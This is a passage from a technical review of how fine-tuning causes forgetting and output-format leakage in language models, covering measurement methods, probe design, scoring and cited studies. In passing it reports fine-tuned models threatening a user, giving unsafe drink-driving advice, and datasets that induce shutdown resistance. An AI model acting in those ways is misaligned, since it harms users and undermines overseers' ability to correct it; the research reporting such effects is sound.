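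Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on sequences of tasks, mostly with LoRA. As performance on an older task fell, its function vector usually drifted from the original, and it tended to move back when performance recovered. They then added the original vector for HellaSwag, the test of choosing an ending, while the models answered, which raised the score by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. Subtracting the vector of the most recent training task raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

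This is good evidence that part of the loss came from choosing the wrong task. But the recovery was incomplete, since all four original models had scored at least 57.9. The gains from adding a vector are also the best results from five layers, which overstates how well the method works.

After Llama-2-7b-chat was fine-tuned on a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score without examples in the prompt fell from 57.89 to 47.37. With five solved examples, it fell from 58.95 to 24.21, about the level of guessing. The model could still do much of the task, but examples meant to identify the task now lowered its score. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the examples activating a function learned in the recent training.

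A changed function vector is ambiguous without such interventions. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) treats a large change as a possible sign that the underlying circuit has been damaged or erased. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that the set of influential heads shifted during training, which is consistent with either reading.

Naming the task in the prompt can also restore a skill. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) describes a model that, after training on a new task, failed all 408 requests from an older one. When the prompt included the identifier of the right procedure, it completed 69.85% of them. The identifier revealed part of the answer, but no steps or input values. Qwen3-8B without the training completed none of the requests with the same help, so the earlier phase had taught the procedures and the model had kept many of them.

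### Overwritten weights

A new phase of fine-tuning may also change the weights that carry out the old skill. Reminding the model of the task would then help little, and the damage would depend on how much the new changes overlap with the weights the skill needs.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning damage circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A circuit is a group of model components that together perform a function. Supervised fine-tuning on science tasks taught the model faster but disrupted more of its existing circuits. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its earlier abilities but sometimes learned the new task less well.

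In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They then gave each version ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics solutions, faulty code or news summaries. The table shows the percentage of its mathematics accuracy that each model retained, calculated from the published scores, first averaged over three benchmarks and then for MATH500 alone.

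| Later training | GRPO, average | Fine-tuned, average | GRPO, MATH500 | Fine-tuned, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics | 49.7 | 50.0 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| Faulty code | 84.3 | 78.0 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| News summaries | 95.0 | 72.6 | 99.5 | 97.0 |

Judged by average scores, models retained mathematics learned through reinforcement learning much better after unrelated training, but this advantage disappeared when the later data was also mathematical. Most of the 22-point gap in the averages comes from two competitions with 30 questions each. On MATH500, the gap after training on summarisation is only 2.5 points.

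*Mind the Domain Gap* bases its explanation on the shape of the weight changes. Any change to a table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, which researchers can rank by size. Keeping only the eight largest patterns in each table preserved 83% of the improvement from GRPO, but only 27% of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning. Removing the largest pattern left 81% of the GRPO improvement and 95% of the supervised fine-tuning improvement. A skill concentrated in a few patterns should survive later updates unless they alter those patterns. The paper did not measure how much the later updates altered them, so this link is an inference.

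A further problem with the mathematical condition is that its solutions were deliberately wrong. Both models ended below the 73.0% that Qwen3-4B scored on MATH500 before this training, so they may have learned to write bad solutions as well as lost good methods. This matters because the function vector study found the opposite pattern, with more forgetting when the old and new tasks had less similar vectors. Competition between tasks and damage to shared weights could each be the main cause in different settings, but an experiment with correct mathematics would be a fairer test.

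The choice of algorithm may matter less than the source of the training text. A control model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the GRPO model's correct solutions recovered much of GRPO's advantage on the other domains. This result helps answer a question left open by Huan and colleagues, whose comparison varied both the method and the source of the text. But *Mind the Domain Gap* counts only correct answers, so its results do not show whether a model's mathematics got worse or its answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read.

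### Suppression before erosion

Fine-tuning can first hide a skill and later damage it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* studied this in a small model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. The model almost stopped generating French within 100 steps. To test whether it could still process French, the researchers compared its activations for coherent French sentences with those for the same tokens in random order. The two became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was then losing its ability to process French structure.

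In the paper's artificial grammar, the gap between the two processes was far larger, and changes to the learning rate η helped explain it. The number of steps needed for each was roughly

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erosion}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Suppression comes from updates that keep moving the weights in the same direction, so the distance they move grows in proportion to the number of steps. Erosion comes from random differences between batches of data, which partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression three times as fast and erosion nine times as fast. These experiments narrowed the training data to part of what the model already knew, so the timing may differ when a new phase introduces unfamiliar material.

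Palit and colleagues separated the two processes in the language model OLMo 2 1B by editing its weights. They first fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the old facts they tracked, and recall of the old facts collapsed. They then removed the largest pattern from the change to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. A shift shared across the old facts had hidden the ones that returned, and a slower decline specific to each fact remained.

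The shift sometimes reversed without any editing. When the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts recovered as the model learned the new ones. When the new facts matched real products to their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. A shared format also stays useful while training continues on the same kind of answer, which may be why format leakage seldom goes away on its own. This explanation extrapolates from facts to formats, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

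### How a small shift grows in generated text

Whatever its cause, a change in the model's probabilities can be much smaller than the failure it produces, as with the 5% shift towards code described earlier. Even a 2% chance of switching at every token is enough, if it does not depend on what the model has written so far and the model never switches back. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains code is

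$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

This gives about 64% for 50 tokens and 98% for 200.

The same shift would raise the loss on a fixed passage of real prose by only about 0.02 per token, and perplexity by about 2%, again assuming that the added probability comes proportionally from all the other tokens.

Treating the switch as permanent is a reasonable simplification. After a licence notice and an import statement, more code is the most likely continuation even for an undamaged model, because files that begin this way rarely turn into history essays. Further training only has to cause the first switch, and ordinary next-token prediction then keeps the output in code. This probably explains why none of Ganguli's published samples returned to an English essay. If the model also had a 2% chance per token of returning to prose, 64% of the answers would still contain some code, but only about 44% would be in code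 at the 50th token.

A constant rate is less realistic, since a switch is probably more likely at the end of a sentence or paragraph than in the middle of a phrase. The rate also depends on the sampling temperature. If prose and code were each a single candidate token, a temperature of 0.7 would reduce the 2% to about 0.4%, and only 17% of 50-token answers would contain code. The same model's leakage rate can therefore vary widely with temperature and answer length.

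## How leakage is detected and measured

A leakage rate means little without a fixed procedure. In a complete test, the tester writes probe prompts for every domain, samples answers from each checkpoint at the same settings, labels the kind of text in each answer, and compares the results with those of the reference model.

### Probe prompts with and without cues

A probe set needs prompts from every earlier phase, ordinary requests that belong to no phase, and prompts from the newest domain. The prompts from the newest domain show whether the model has learned the new material at all. If that domain is programming, for example, the model should answer these prompts with code.

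Prompts used to test for leakage should not hint at any domain. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, used 200 prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", with no medical, programming, numerical, foreign-language or storytelling vocabulary. If an answer contains code, the prompt did not suggest it. Rane also fixed the prompts and the scoring program before training the models, so the prompts could not be chosen for their striking answers.

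Neutral prompts alone would miss leakage that depends on a cue, as in the GPT-4o models that gave misaligned answers mainly when the prompt mentioned a Python string. To test a suspected cue, the tester can write each prompt in two versions that differ only in that cue. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, did this with Tülu 3, an open chat model whose training data is public. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX and 65% of the solutions used SymPy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX was almost absent from the questions in the other mathematics datasets. The researchers therefore added LaTeX to questions from a separate collection without changing their meaning, and measured

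$$\text{cue effect} = P(\text{SymPy} \mid \text{with LaTeX}) - P(\text{SymPy} \mid \text{without LaTeX})$$

SymPy appeared 50% more often in answers to the altered questions. Accuracy fell because the model could not run the code and often invented wrong results.

When Murray and colleagues tested Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, several kinds of inappropriate behaviour became much rarer but did not disappear. A developer should therefore test a model with the system prompt its users will have, and also without one if other companies can call the model directly.

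### Sampling settings

Every checkpoint should be tested with the same temperature, cut-off for unlikely tokens, length limit, system prompt and prompt template, because a change in any of these can look like an effect of training. The length limit should be high enough to include switches in format or content that come late in an answer.

Some testers use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives one repeatable answer per prompt. This can miss a leak that occurs in a minority of answers. Tülu 3, for example, answered some simple questions with an unrequested short story in about 8% of samples at temperature 1. Even ten samples of such a prompt would miss the leak about 43% of the time (0.92^10 ≈ 0.43). To estimate what users will see, a test needs to sample at the temperature used in deployment.

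### Labelling the answers

A label has to record both the kind of text in an answer and whether the prompt called for it. In one of Murray and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.1 turned a message listing what to do in different kinds of weather into a Python program. A simple rule can find the code, but judging whether it was wanted requires reading the prompt. The easiest solution is to list the acceptable output types with each prompt. For example, a request to calculate compound interest over 30 years might reasonably get either a formula or a short script, so neither should count as leakage.

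The list of output types must cover every fine-tuning phase. Ganguli assigned seven labels by hand, but none was for biomedical text, so leaked medical prose would probably have counted as ordinary prose. One label per answer is also not enough when an answer starts in English and ends in Chinese. Recording every type present and where the first switch occurs avoids this problem.

Pattern rules are the simplest labelling tool. A program can search for the three backticks that open a code block, the LaTeX command for a box, or a list of words, as OpenAI did to find mentions of goblins. They are fast and repeatable, but they find only the patterns their author anticipated. Base models often write code without backticks, as in all of Ganguli's published examples, and chat models sometimes put poems or tables between backticks. Searching for words such as "import" and "return" catches more code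 but also flags ordinary prose, such as essays about trade.

A parser checks whether text follows the grammar of a programming language. It can detect code that has no backticks, but it also accepts some short answers that aren't code. "True" is a valid Python expression, and so is "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", which Python parses as a pair of variable names. Real code often fails the test because the length limit cut it off before a bracket was closed or because an English sentence precedes it. A better rule tests each block of lines separately and requires at least one import, assignment or function definition.

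Checking the script is a good first step in detecting a leaked language. Chinese characters in an answer to an English prompt are easy to count, although Japanese uses many of the same characters. Distinguishing English from Spanish requires a language-identification program because both use the Latin alphabet. Such programs are unreliable on very short answers ("no" is a word in both languages). Running the program on each sentence also catches brief switches between languages.

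A classifier trained on sample texts from each domain can recognise content that has no fixed pattern, such as the style of a medical abstract. It assigns every answer to one of those domains, even gibberish or a mixture, unless its training examples include such cases. It may also have learned to recognise only clean documents, which would make it less reliable on the broken text of a damaged model.

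### Model judges and human checks

A second language model can judge what kind of text a response is and whether it suits the prompt. Its instructions need to describe acceptable answers as carefully as unacceptable ones. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models threatened their users. They instructed the judge not to count a stern warning about an outside risk, a refusal or a plain insult as a threat, and defined four levels from no match to strong match.

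The judge still had to interpret odd cases. One user wrote that if the model got a recipe conversion wrong, they would report the conversation and have the model scrapped. The fine-tuned model, which had only 1.7 billion parameters, replied that if the user made a mistake, it would scrap the conversation and report them. The judge scored this reply as a strong threat, but a model this small may have been repeating the user's sentence with the roles reversed.

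High agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, had a second model re-score 1,200 answers for traits such as narcissism and cooperation. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order, but the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human opinion. Judgments that compare two texts can be less stable. Ye and colleagues asked a model which of two datasets looked more natural, presenting each pair in both orders. Among the 2,899 pairs for which the model expressed a preference both times, its preference changed with the order in 41.7%.

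Hunter and colleagues' judge first checked whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, and they discarded answers that did not. This is sensible for measuring traits, but it could remove the answers that show leakage. A Python program written in reply to a question about cooperation gives no evidence about cooperation, so they would discard it. A leakage test should keep such answers and count them by type.

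Human labellers are needed mainly to measure the errors of the automatic tools. They should read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Suppose the tool flags a share s of real leaks and a share f of clean answers, and the true leakage rate is r. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

If a tool flags 90% of the answers that contain leakage (s) and 2% of those that don't (f), and the true leakage rate (r) is 1%, it flags 2.88% of all answers, and more than two thirds of those are false alarms. Once people have checked answers by hand to measure s and f, the tester can find r by solving the equation flagged rate = sr + f(1 − r).

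Comparing against the reference model removes much of this error. If s and f are the same for both checkpoints, the false alarms cancel and the observed difference is (s − f) times the true difference. But s and f may change with training. For example, if the model writes longer or more technical answers after training, the tool has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### The leakage matrix

The labels form a table with a row for each prompt domain and a column for each output type. Each entry of this leakage matrix is

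$$L_{d,k} = \frac{\text{answers of type } k \text{ to prompts from domain } d}{\text{all answers to prompts from domain } d}$$

The leakage rate for type k uses only the domains where k does not belong. If O_k is the set of those domains and n_d is the number of answers in domain d, then

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{d \in O_k} n_d L_{d,k}}{\sum_{d \in O_k} n_d}, \qquad \text{excess}_k = R_k^{\text{new}} - R_k^{\text{reference}}$$

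The following numbers are invented. A tester gives a model 200 prompts from each of three domains, before and after Python training, and samples one answer to each. None of the history or mathematics prompts calls for code. "Other" includes repetition and gibberish.

| Prompt domain | Checkpoint | Prose | Code | Formulas | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Reference | 196 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
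| History | After Python | 170 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Reference | 70 | 6 | 122 | 2 |
| Mathematics | After Python | 58 | 44 | 95 | 3 |
| Programming | Reference | 24 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
| Programming | After Python | 8 | 190 | 0 | 2 |

After the Python phase, 70 of the 400 answers to history and mathematics prompts contained code, a leakage rate of 17.5%. The reference model's rate was 7 in 400, or 1.75%, so the excess was 15.75 percentage points. Including the programming prompts would raise the rates to 43% after training and 30% before, but those figures would mostly reflect how many programming questions the tester asked.

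The problem is worst for mathematics, where code rose by 19 points, compared with 12.5 points for history. The combined rate does not show this difference, and it would change if the tester used more mathematics prompts, even with the same model. A report should therefore give each row separately.

A matrix for one phase may not predict what happens when the order of training is reversed. Hunter and colleagues trained separate models on 24 traits and measured every trait in each model. With supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of training B on A (rank correlation 0.18). If output types behave similarly, a low rate of code in mathematics answers is weak evidence about whether later mathematics training will put formulas in code.

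### How many answers a test needs

If the true leakage rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no leak is (1 − p) to the power of n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When none of n sampled answers shows leakage, the true leakage rate can still be above zero. For 18 clean answers, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 15%. For three, the number of prose prompts in Ganguli's set, the limit is 63%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. For large n, the limit is approximately 3/n.

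Comparing two checkpoints takes more answers, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% therefore takes about 770 answers per checkpoint.

These formulas assume independent answers, but repeated samples of one prompt are not independent. Murray and colleagues found an unusually clear example in Claude Haiku 4.5, which often denied that 2 + 5 = 7 when asked to confirm it. They tried 60 versions of the question and sampled each 20 times. The model wrongly said no in all 20 samples for 33 versions and in none for 16. For those 49 versions, the 19 samples after the first added almost no information.

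A correction for this uses ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With m samples per prompt and n answers in total, the effective number of independent answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The published figures for Haiku imply a ρ of about 0.9, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 66 independent ones, barely more than the number of prompts. The test is weaker still as a measure of arithmetic, because all 60 prompts are about the same sum. Most leaks probably depend less on exact wording, but with a fixed budget of 300 samples, it is still better to use 300 prompts once each than 15 prompts 20 times each.

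When a test uses several samples per prompt, the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers. Rane applied the same principle to training datasets. In one test, a classifier predicted a model's training domain from its weights with 42% accuracy, against 20% by chance. Treating each model as independent gave a 95% interval of 25% to 58%. Grouping the two models trained on each dataset widened the interval to 19% to 64%, which includes the chance rate.

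Results also vary between training runs, and testing with more prompts cannot reduce this variation. Ye and colleagues retrained models on 540 small datasets that had previously produced a particular side effect. Only 66% produced it again by the same standard, and most of those that failed had shown a weak effect the first time. A tester needs to repeat the training to learn what a dataset does, and not just how one checkpoint behaves.

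### Training on nothing in particular

An excess over the reference model shows that a fine-tuning phase changed the outputs, but not that the phase's subject caused the change, because almost any fine-tuning can disturb a model. To measure this ordinary drift, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each of three models on neutral control data, which was built like their trait datasets but designed to teach "nothing in particular".

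On Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. The model's concern for the user, for example, fell by 0.34 standard deviations after neutral training and by an average of 0.99 after training on other traits. Someone who compared the trained models only with the original would attribute the entire 0.99 drop to the traits in the training data.

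The average side effects of trait training on Qwen3.5-9B closely matched the differences between this chat model and its base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone part of the chat training. A similar effect on output types could make a chat model ramble or continue a question instead of answering it. That would be output regression but not leakage from the new domain, because it would happen whatever the new data contained.

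For a leakage test, the neutral control should match the real phase in everything but content, including the number of tokens, the learning rate and the number of steps. Ye and colleagues used such controls to set a threshold. They had first counted a side effect as real if it clearly exceeded the rate in the untuned model, but then found that ordinary chat data could pass this test for some behaviours. They therefore fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and required

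$$\text{score} > \bar{x}_{\text{neutral}} + 3\,s_{\text{neutral}}$$

where the two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the 40 neutral scores. Forty neutral runs are affordable with 150 examples each. After a phase of a billion tokens, two or three may be the most a developer can manage, and the standard deviation will then be very rough.

A more specific control removes only the suspected cause from the training data. Tülu 3 tends to end solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. When Murray and colleagues trained models on the same data without the phrase, the models never used it, which shows that the phrase came from the fine-tuning examples and not from pretraining.

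Tracing leaked text to a particular document is harder. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last stage of a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining with some documents swapped in. They paired similar documents and randomly chose which of each pair to include. Training on related papers raised the log-probability of scientific papers the model had never seen by 0.042 per token. Papers included in training gained only 0.023 more than their excluded partners. A model that becomes more likely to write a certain licence notice may therefore have learned from other files with similar notices.

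### Searching for unexpected leaks

All these tests look for types of output that someone has already thought of. Ye and colleagues tested how well people can anticipate the effects of training data. They used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that looked fairly ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. One consisted largely of kitchen and other household questions, and a model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home.

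Twenty-one machine-learning researchers examined samples from 64 of these datasets and chose the likely side effect from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because a dataset often had several side effects and any of them counted. When the only correct answer was the effect the search had targeted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

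These figures overstate the difficulty for ordinary training data, since the search favoured datasets with hard-to-predict effects. The effects were also behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, rather than output formats. Even so, testing only for expected leaks is clearly a poor approach. In a follow-up check of 18 behaviours, 96% of the datasets that produced their intended side effect also produced at least one other.

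Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for problems instead of testing a fixed list. It starts with thousands of short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian", and combines up to five of them in each new prompt. A judge scores the model's answers from 0 to 100 for a given fault, such as unnecessary code. The program stores the prompts that produced the worst answers, and gives each description a the weight

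$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where s_j is the fault score of stored prompt j and A_j is the set of descriptions used to write it. Descriptions with higher weights appear more often in the next round, so the search concentrates on the kinds of prompt that cause trouble.

When the researchers searched for unnecessary code, they found it in 47% of the final 75 outputs from Tülu 3, 32% from Claude Opus 4.5 and none from GPT-5.1. These percentages are not leakage rates, because the search program selected for the worst prompts. The zero for GPT-5.1 does not show that the fault was absent, since that model wrote the weather program described above.

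A search also picks out some answers that were bad only by chance, so the prompts it finds need to be sampled again. Murray and colleagues took 45 of the top prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled each version 100 times. For most of the faults, the models still failed in tens of percent of the samples on average.

The search can also reveal cues that nobody would have put in a probe set. Tülu 3 often wrote unrequested code when a prompt used very formal language. The researchers traced this to the training data, where 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" come from a single programming dataset. A tester could add pairs of formal and informal prompts to the probe set.

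Rane's fingerprinting study uses a different kind of broad test, which needs no list of faults. Rane fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 18 datasets, twice on each, from five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories). Rane then trained a simple classifier to predict each model's training domain from its answers to the 200 neutral prompts. The classifier's training data excluded models fine-tuned on the same dataset as the model being tested, so it had to rely on features shared across the domain.

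The classifier identified the training domain correctly 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. Adding the model's token probabilities to the generated text did not improve its accuracy. Something about the training domain had therefore carried over into the text of answers about morning routines and similar subjects. Code and mathematics were the hardest domains to tell apart, accounting for 4 of the 13 errors.

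A developer could use the same method after a new training phase. If a classifier can identify from neutral answers what the model last trained on, the phase has affected prompts outside its domain. KL divergence and token rank shift can also show that outputs have changed, but a fingerprint points to a domain. A fingerprint does not show that the answers are worse, because the classifier may be using harmless differences in length or word choice. Rane tested only one very small model, and with 36 fine-tuned copies, the 95% interval for the 64% runs from 42% to 86%.

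## Telling lost knowledge from a wrong output format

Neither the leakage rate nor accuracy shows whether the model still knows the right answers. Accuracy is lower both when the model has forgotten an answer and when it gives the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Every answer to a test question falls into one of four cases. Let a, b, c and d be their shares of all answers:

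| | Right content | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Right format | a | b |
| Wrong format | c | d |

Strict scoring gives credit only for right content in the right format, so the strict score is S = a. Lenient scoring gives credit for right content in any format, so the lenient score is L = a + c. Because S = L − c, any drop in the strict score splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}} = (L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}) + (c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}})$$

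The first part is a loss of right content. The second is a rise in right answers that have the wrong format.

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 200 multiple-choice science questions that must be answered with a letter. Before a new training phase, the model gives 150 correct letters and 4 correct answers in words. Afterward, it gives 50 correct letters and 84 correct answers in words. The strict score, which counts only letters, falls from 75% to 25%, while the lenient score, which counts both, falls from 77% to 67%. Format therefore accounts for 40 of the 50 points lost on the strict score.

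Lenient scoring works only if the answer shows whether the model has retained the relevant knowledge. Suppose 30 of the 66 remaining answers are bounding boxes. The model might be able to choose the right option for all of those questions or for none of them, so its real content score could be anywhere from 67% to 82%.

A tester can also make the opposite error and overlook leakage, because accuracy can hold steady while leakage spreads. If the model gives the correct letter and then adds an unrequested Python program, a scorer that checks only the letter will miss the program. Most accuracy tests could have missed the goblins in OpenAI's model outputs for the same reason. A tester therefore needs the leakage rate as well as both scores.

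### GPT-4's code fences

The two scores diverged widely in an early case from a commercial model. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The prompt asked for code only. The share of answers that passed as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

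The June version had started to put triple backticks around its programs. These "code fences" format code in a chat window, but they are not valid Python. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, while the March figure stayed at 52%. This lenient score therefore rose between the two versions, while the strict score, which left the extra text in, fell by 42 points. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. Its strict score fell from 22% to 2%, while its lenient score rose from 46% to 48%.

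Strict scoring can also exaggerate an improvement. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-4 worked inside a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one published example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read it because the answer lacked the required layout. The paper doesn't count how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from format.

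The fences are a clear case of a changed format. But Chen, Zaharia and Zou could see only the two versions' answers, not how OpenAI had trained the models, so nobody can trace the fences to a particular training phase from this evidence.

### Eight tasks in sequence

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the terms superficial and essential forgetting, applied both kinds of scoring to a model with a known training order. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a model with about seven billion weights that takes images and text, on eight tasks. After the last phase, they tested it on all eight. The strict score required the expected answer, and for the lenient score a language model, Qwen1.5-32B, judged the knowledge in each answer. These are the percentages after full fine-tuning, in training order:

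| Task | Expected answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Letter of an option | 2.95 | 73.46 |
| TextVQA | Word or phrase | 36.38 | 57.61 |
| ImageNet | Name of a category | 52.35 | 81.79 |
| GQA | Word or phrase | 46.40 | 59.30 |
| VizWiz | Word or phrase | 33.90 | 45.97 |
| Grounding | Bounding box | 0.00 | 77.75 |
| VQAv2 | Word or phrase | 61.65 | 71.84 |
| OCR-VQA | Word or phrase | 50.00 | 70.64 |
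| Average | | 35.45 | 67.29 |

The 2.95% on ScienceQA is far below guessing, which again points to format. In the published examples, a model trained with LoRA wrote out the text of an option instead of the required letter after the OCR-VQA phase, which calls for answers in words. The same error may explain the low score.

Other examples involve content as well as format. After the ImageNet phase, the model answered "Maillot", an ImageNet category, to a TextVQA question that called for a number, and "Cucumber" to a ScienceQA question. Chen and colleagues count these as superficial forgetting, but such answers don't show whether the model retained the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

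The lenient scores warrant some caution. OCR-VQA was the last task trained, so no later phase could have disturbed it, yet its two scores differ by 20 points. Some of the gap on the other tasks must therefore come from a more generous scorer. Chen and colleagues noticed that the judge often gave a high score to the answer "Yes" even when it was irrelevant. The 77.75% for grounding looks especially unreliable, because in a second version of the experiment, described below, the judge gave this task only 9.10%, while the strict score was again zero.

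A fairer comparison uses backward transfer, which compares each final score with an earlier score from the same scorer. On average, full fine-tuning lowered scores by 30.42 points under the strict measure and 8.65 under the lenient one, so ignoring format removes about 72% of the apparent forgetting. With LoRA, the losses were 28.62 and 16.74 points, a reduction of only about 42%. These percentages are rough because they still depend on the judge.

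### Rewriting a tenth of the training data

If a model loses a format because each training phase uses only one, training on several formats in each phase should preserve it. Chen and colleagues tested this with answer style diversification, in which a second model rewrites some of each task's examples into other styles. The five styles are yes or no, multiple choice, a short answer, an explanation of about 20 words and one of about 50. When 10% of the data is rewritten, each of the four new styles makes up 2.5%, and the total number of examples stays the same.

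The table shows strict scores for LoRA, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Share rewritten | Right after each task's own phase | After all eight phases | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.21 | 41.59 | −28.62 |
| 10% | 65.82 | 46.93 | −18.89 |
| 20% | 68.13 | 47.88 | −20.26 |
| 80% | 63.93 | 46.85 | −17.08 |

Rewriting 10% of the data improved backward transfer by 9.73 points, but 4.39 of those points arose because the model learned the tasks less well in the first place. Final accuracy rose by 5.34 points, about a fifth of the original loss. The method helped more earlier in the sequence. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on the tasks learned so far after each phase, and the method raised the average from 39.53% to 58.61%.

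The effect was much larger with full fine-tuning, where rewriting 20% of the data raised the final strict score on ScienceQA from 2.95% to 74.50%. The new score is close to the judge's estimate of 73.46% for the original model, which makes that estimate more credible. The grounding score stayed at zero, probably because none of the five styles is a bounding box.

The test does not isolate format completely. With LoRA and 10% rewriting, the lenient score also rose, from 61.75% to 68.18%. If only the format had changed, a perfect lenient scorer would have given the same score. Chen and colleagues suggest the judge missed knowledge behind some of the badly formatted answers. They also think rewriting makes the tasks more alike, so each new phase changes the weights less and may preserve some knowledge too.

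SEFE combines this rewriting with a second method, RegLoRA, to reduce essential forgetting. After each task, RegLoRA marks the 2% of entries in the LoRA update BA with the largest absolute values and penalises changes to them during later tasks. Adding RegLoRA to 20% rewriting raised the final strict score from 47.88% to 58.57%, but the lenient score only from 69.59% to 73.29%. Much of the gain was on ImageNet, where the strict score rose by 43.8 points and the lenient score by 16.7. RegLoRA therefore probably preserved formats, such as exact category names, as well as knowledge.

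### Gains and losses on individual questions

An average can also hide changes unrelated to format, because new right answers offset new wrong ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by only 4.2 percentage points between March and June 2023, although 12.2% of its answers changed.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compares a model's answers question by question before and after a training phase. It measures the share of questions that changed from right to wrong (F) and the share that changed from wrong to right (G). The change in accuracy is G − F. If F and G are both 15%, accuracy stays the same even though the model has stopped answering 15% of the questions correctly.

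Lucky guesses complicate the count, since a model may guess right before training and wrong after it. With k options and accuracy A, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of lucky guesses as (1 − A)/(k − 1). They then subtract the expected number of chance reversals:

$$F_{\text{adjusted}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-A_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-A_{\text{after}}),\ 0\right)$$

They adjust G by the same amount. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, the correction is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5.3 percentage points.

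This correction can be too small. Suppose a model knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting another 13.3% right by luck, for 60% accuracy. If training changes nothing but the model guesses again, three quarters of those lucky answers turn wrong, so F is 10%. Subtracting 5.3 points leaves 4.7 points of apparent forgetting, although the model lost no knowledge. Real models repeat some of their guesses. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues believe hardly changed from its starting model, had an adjusted F of only 1.3%. Even so, figures of a few percent may be partly noise.

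The comparison covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. For models that had gone through continued pretraining on code or mathematics, the adjusted percentages were:

| Model after domain training | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
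| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |

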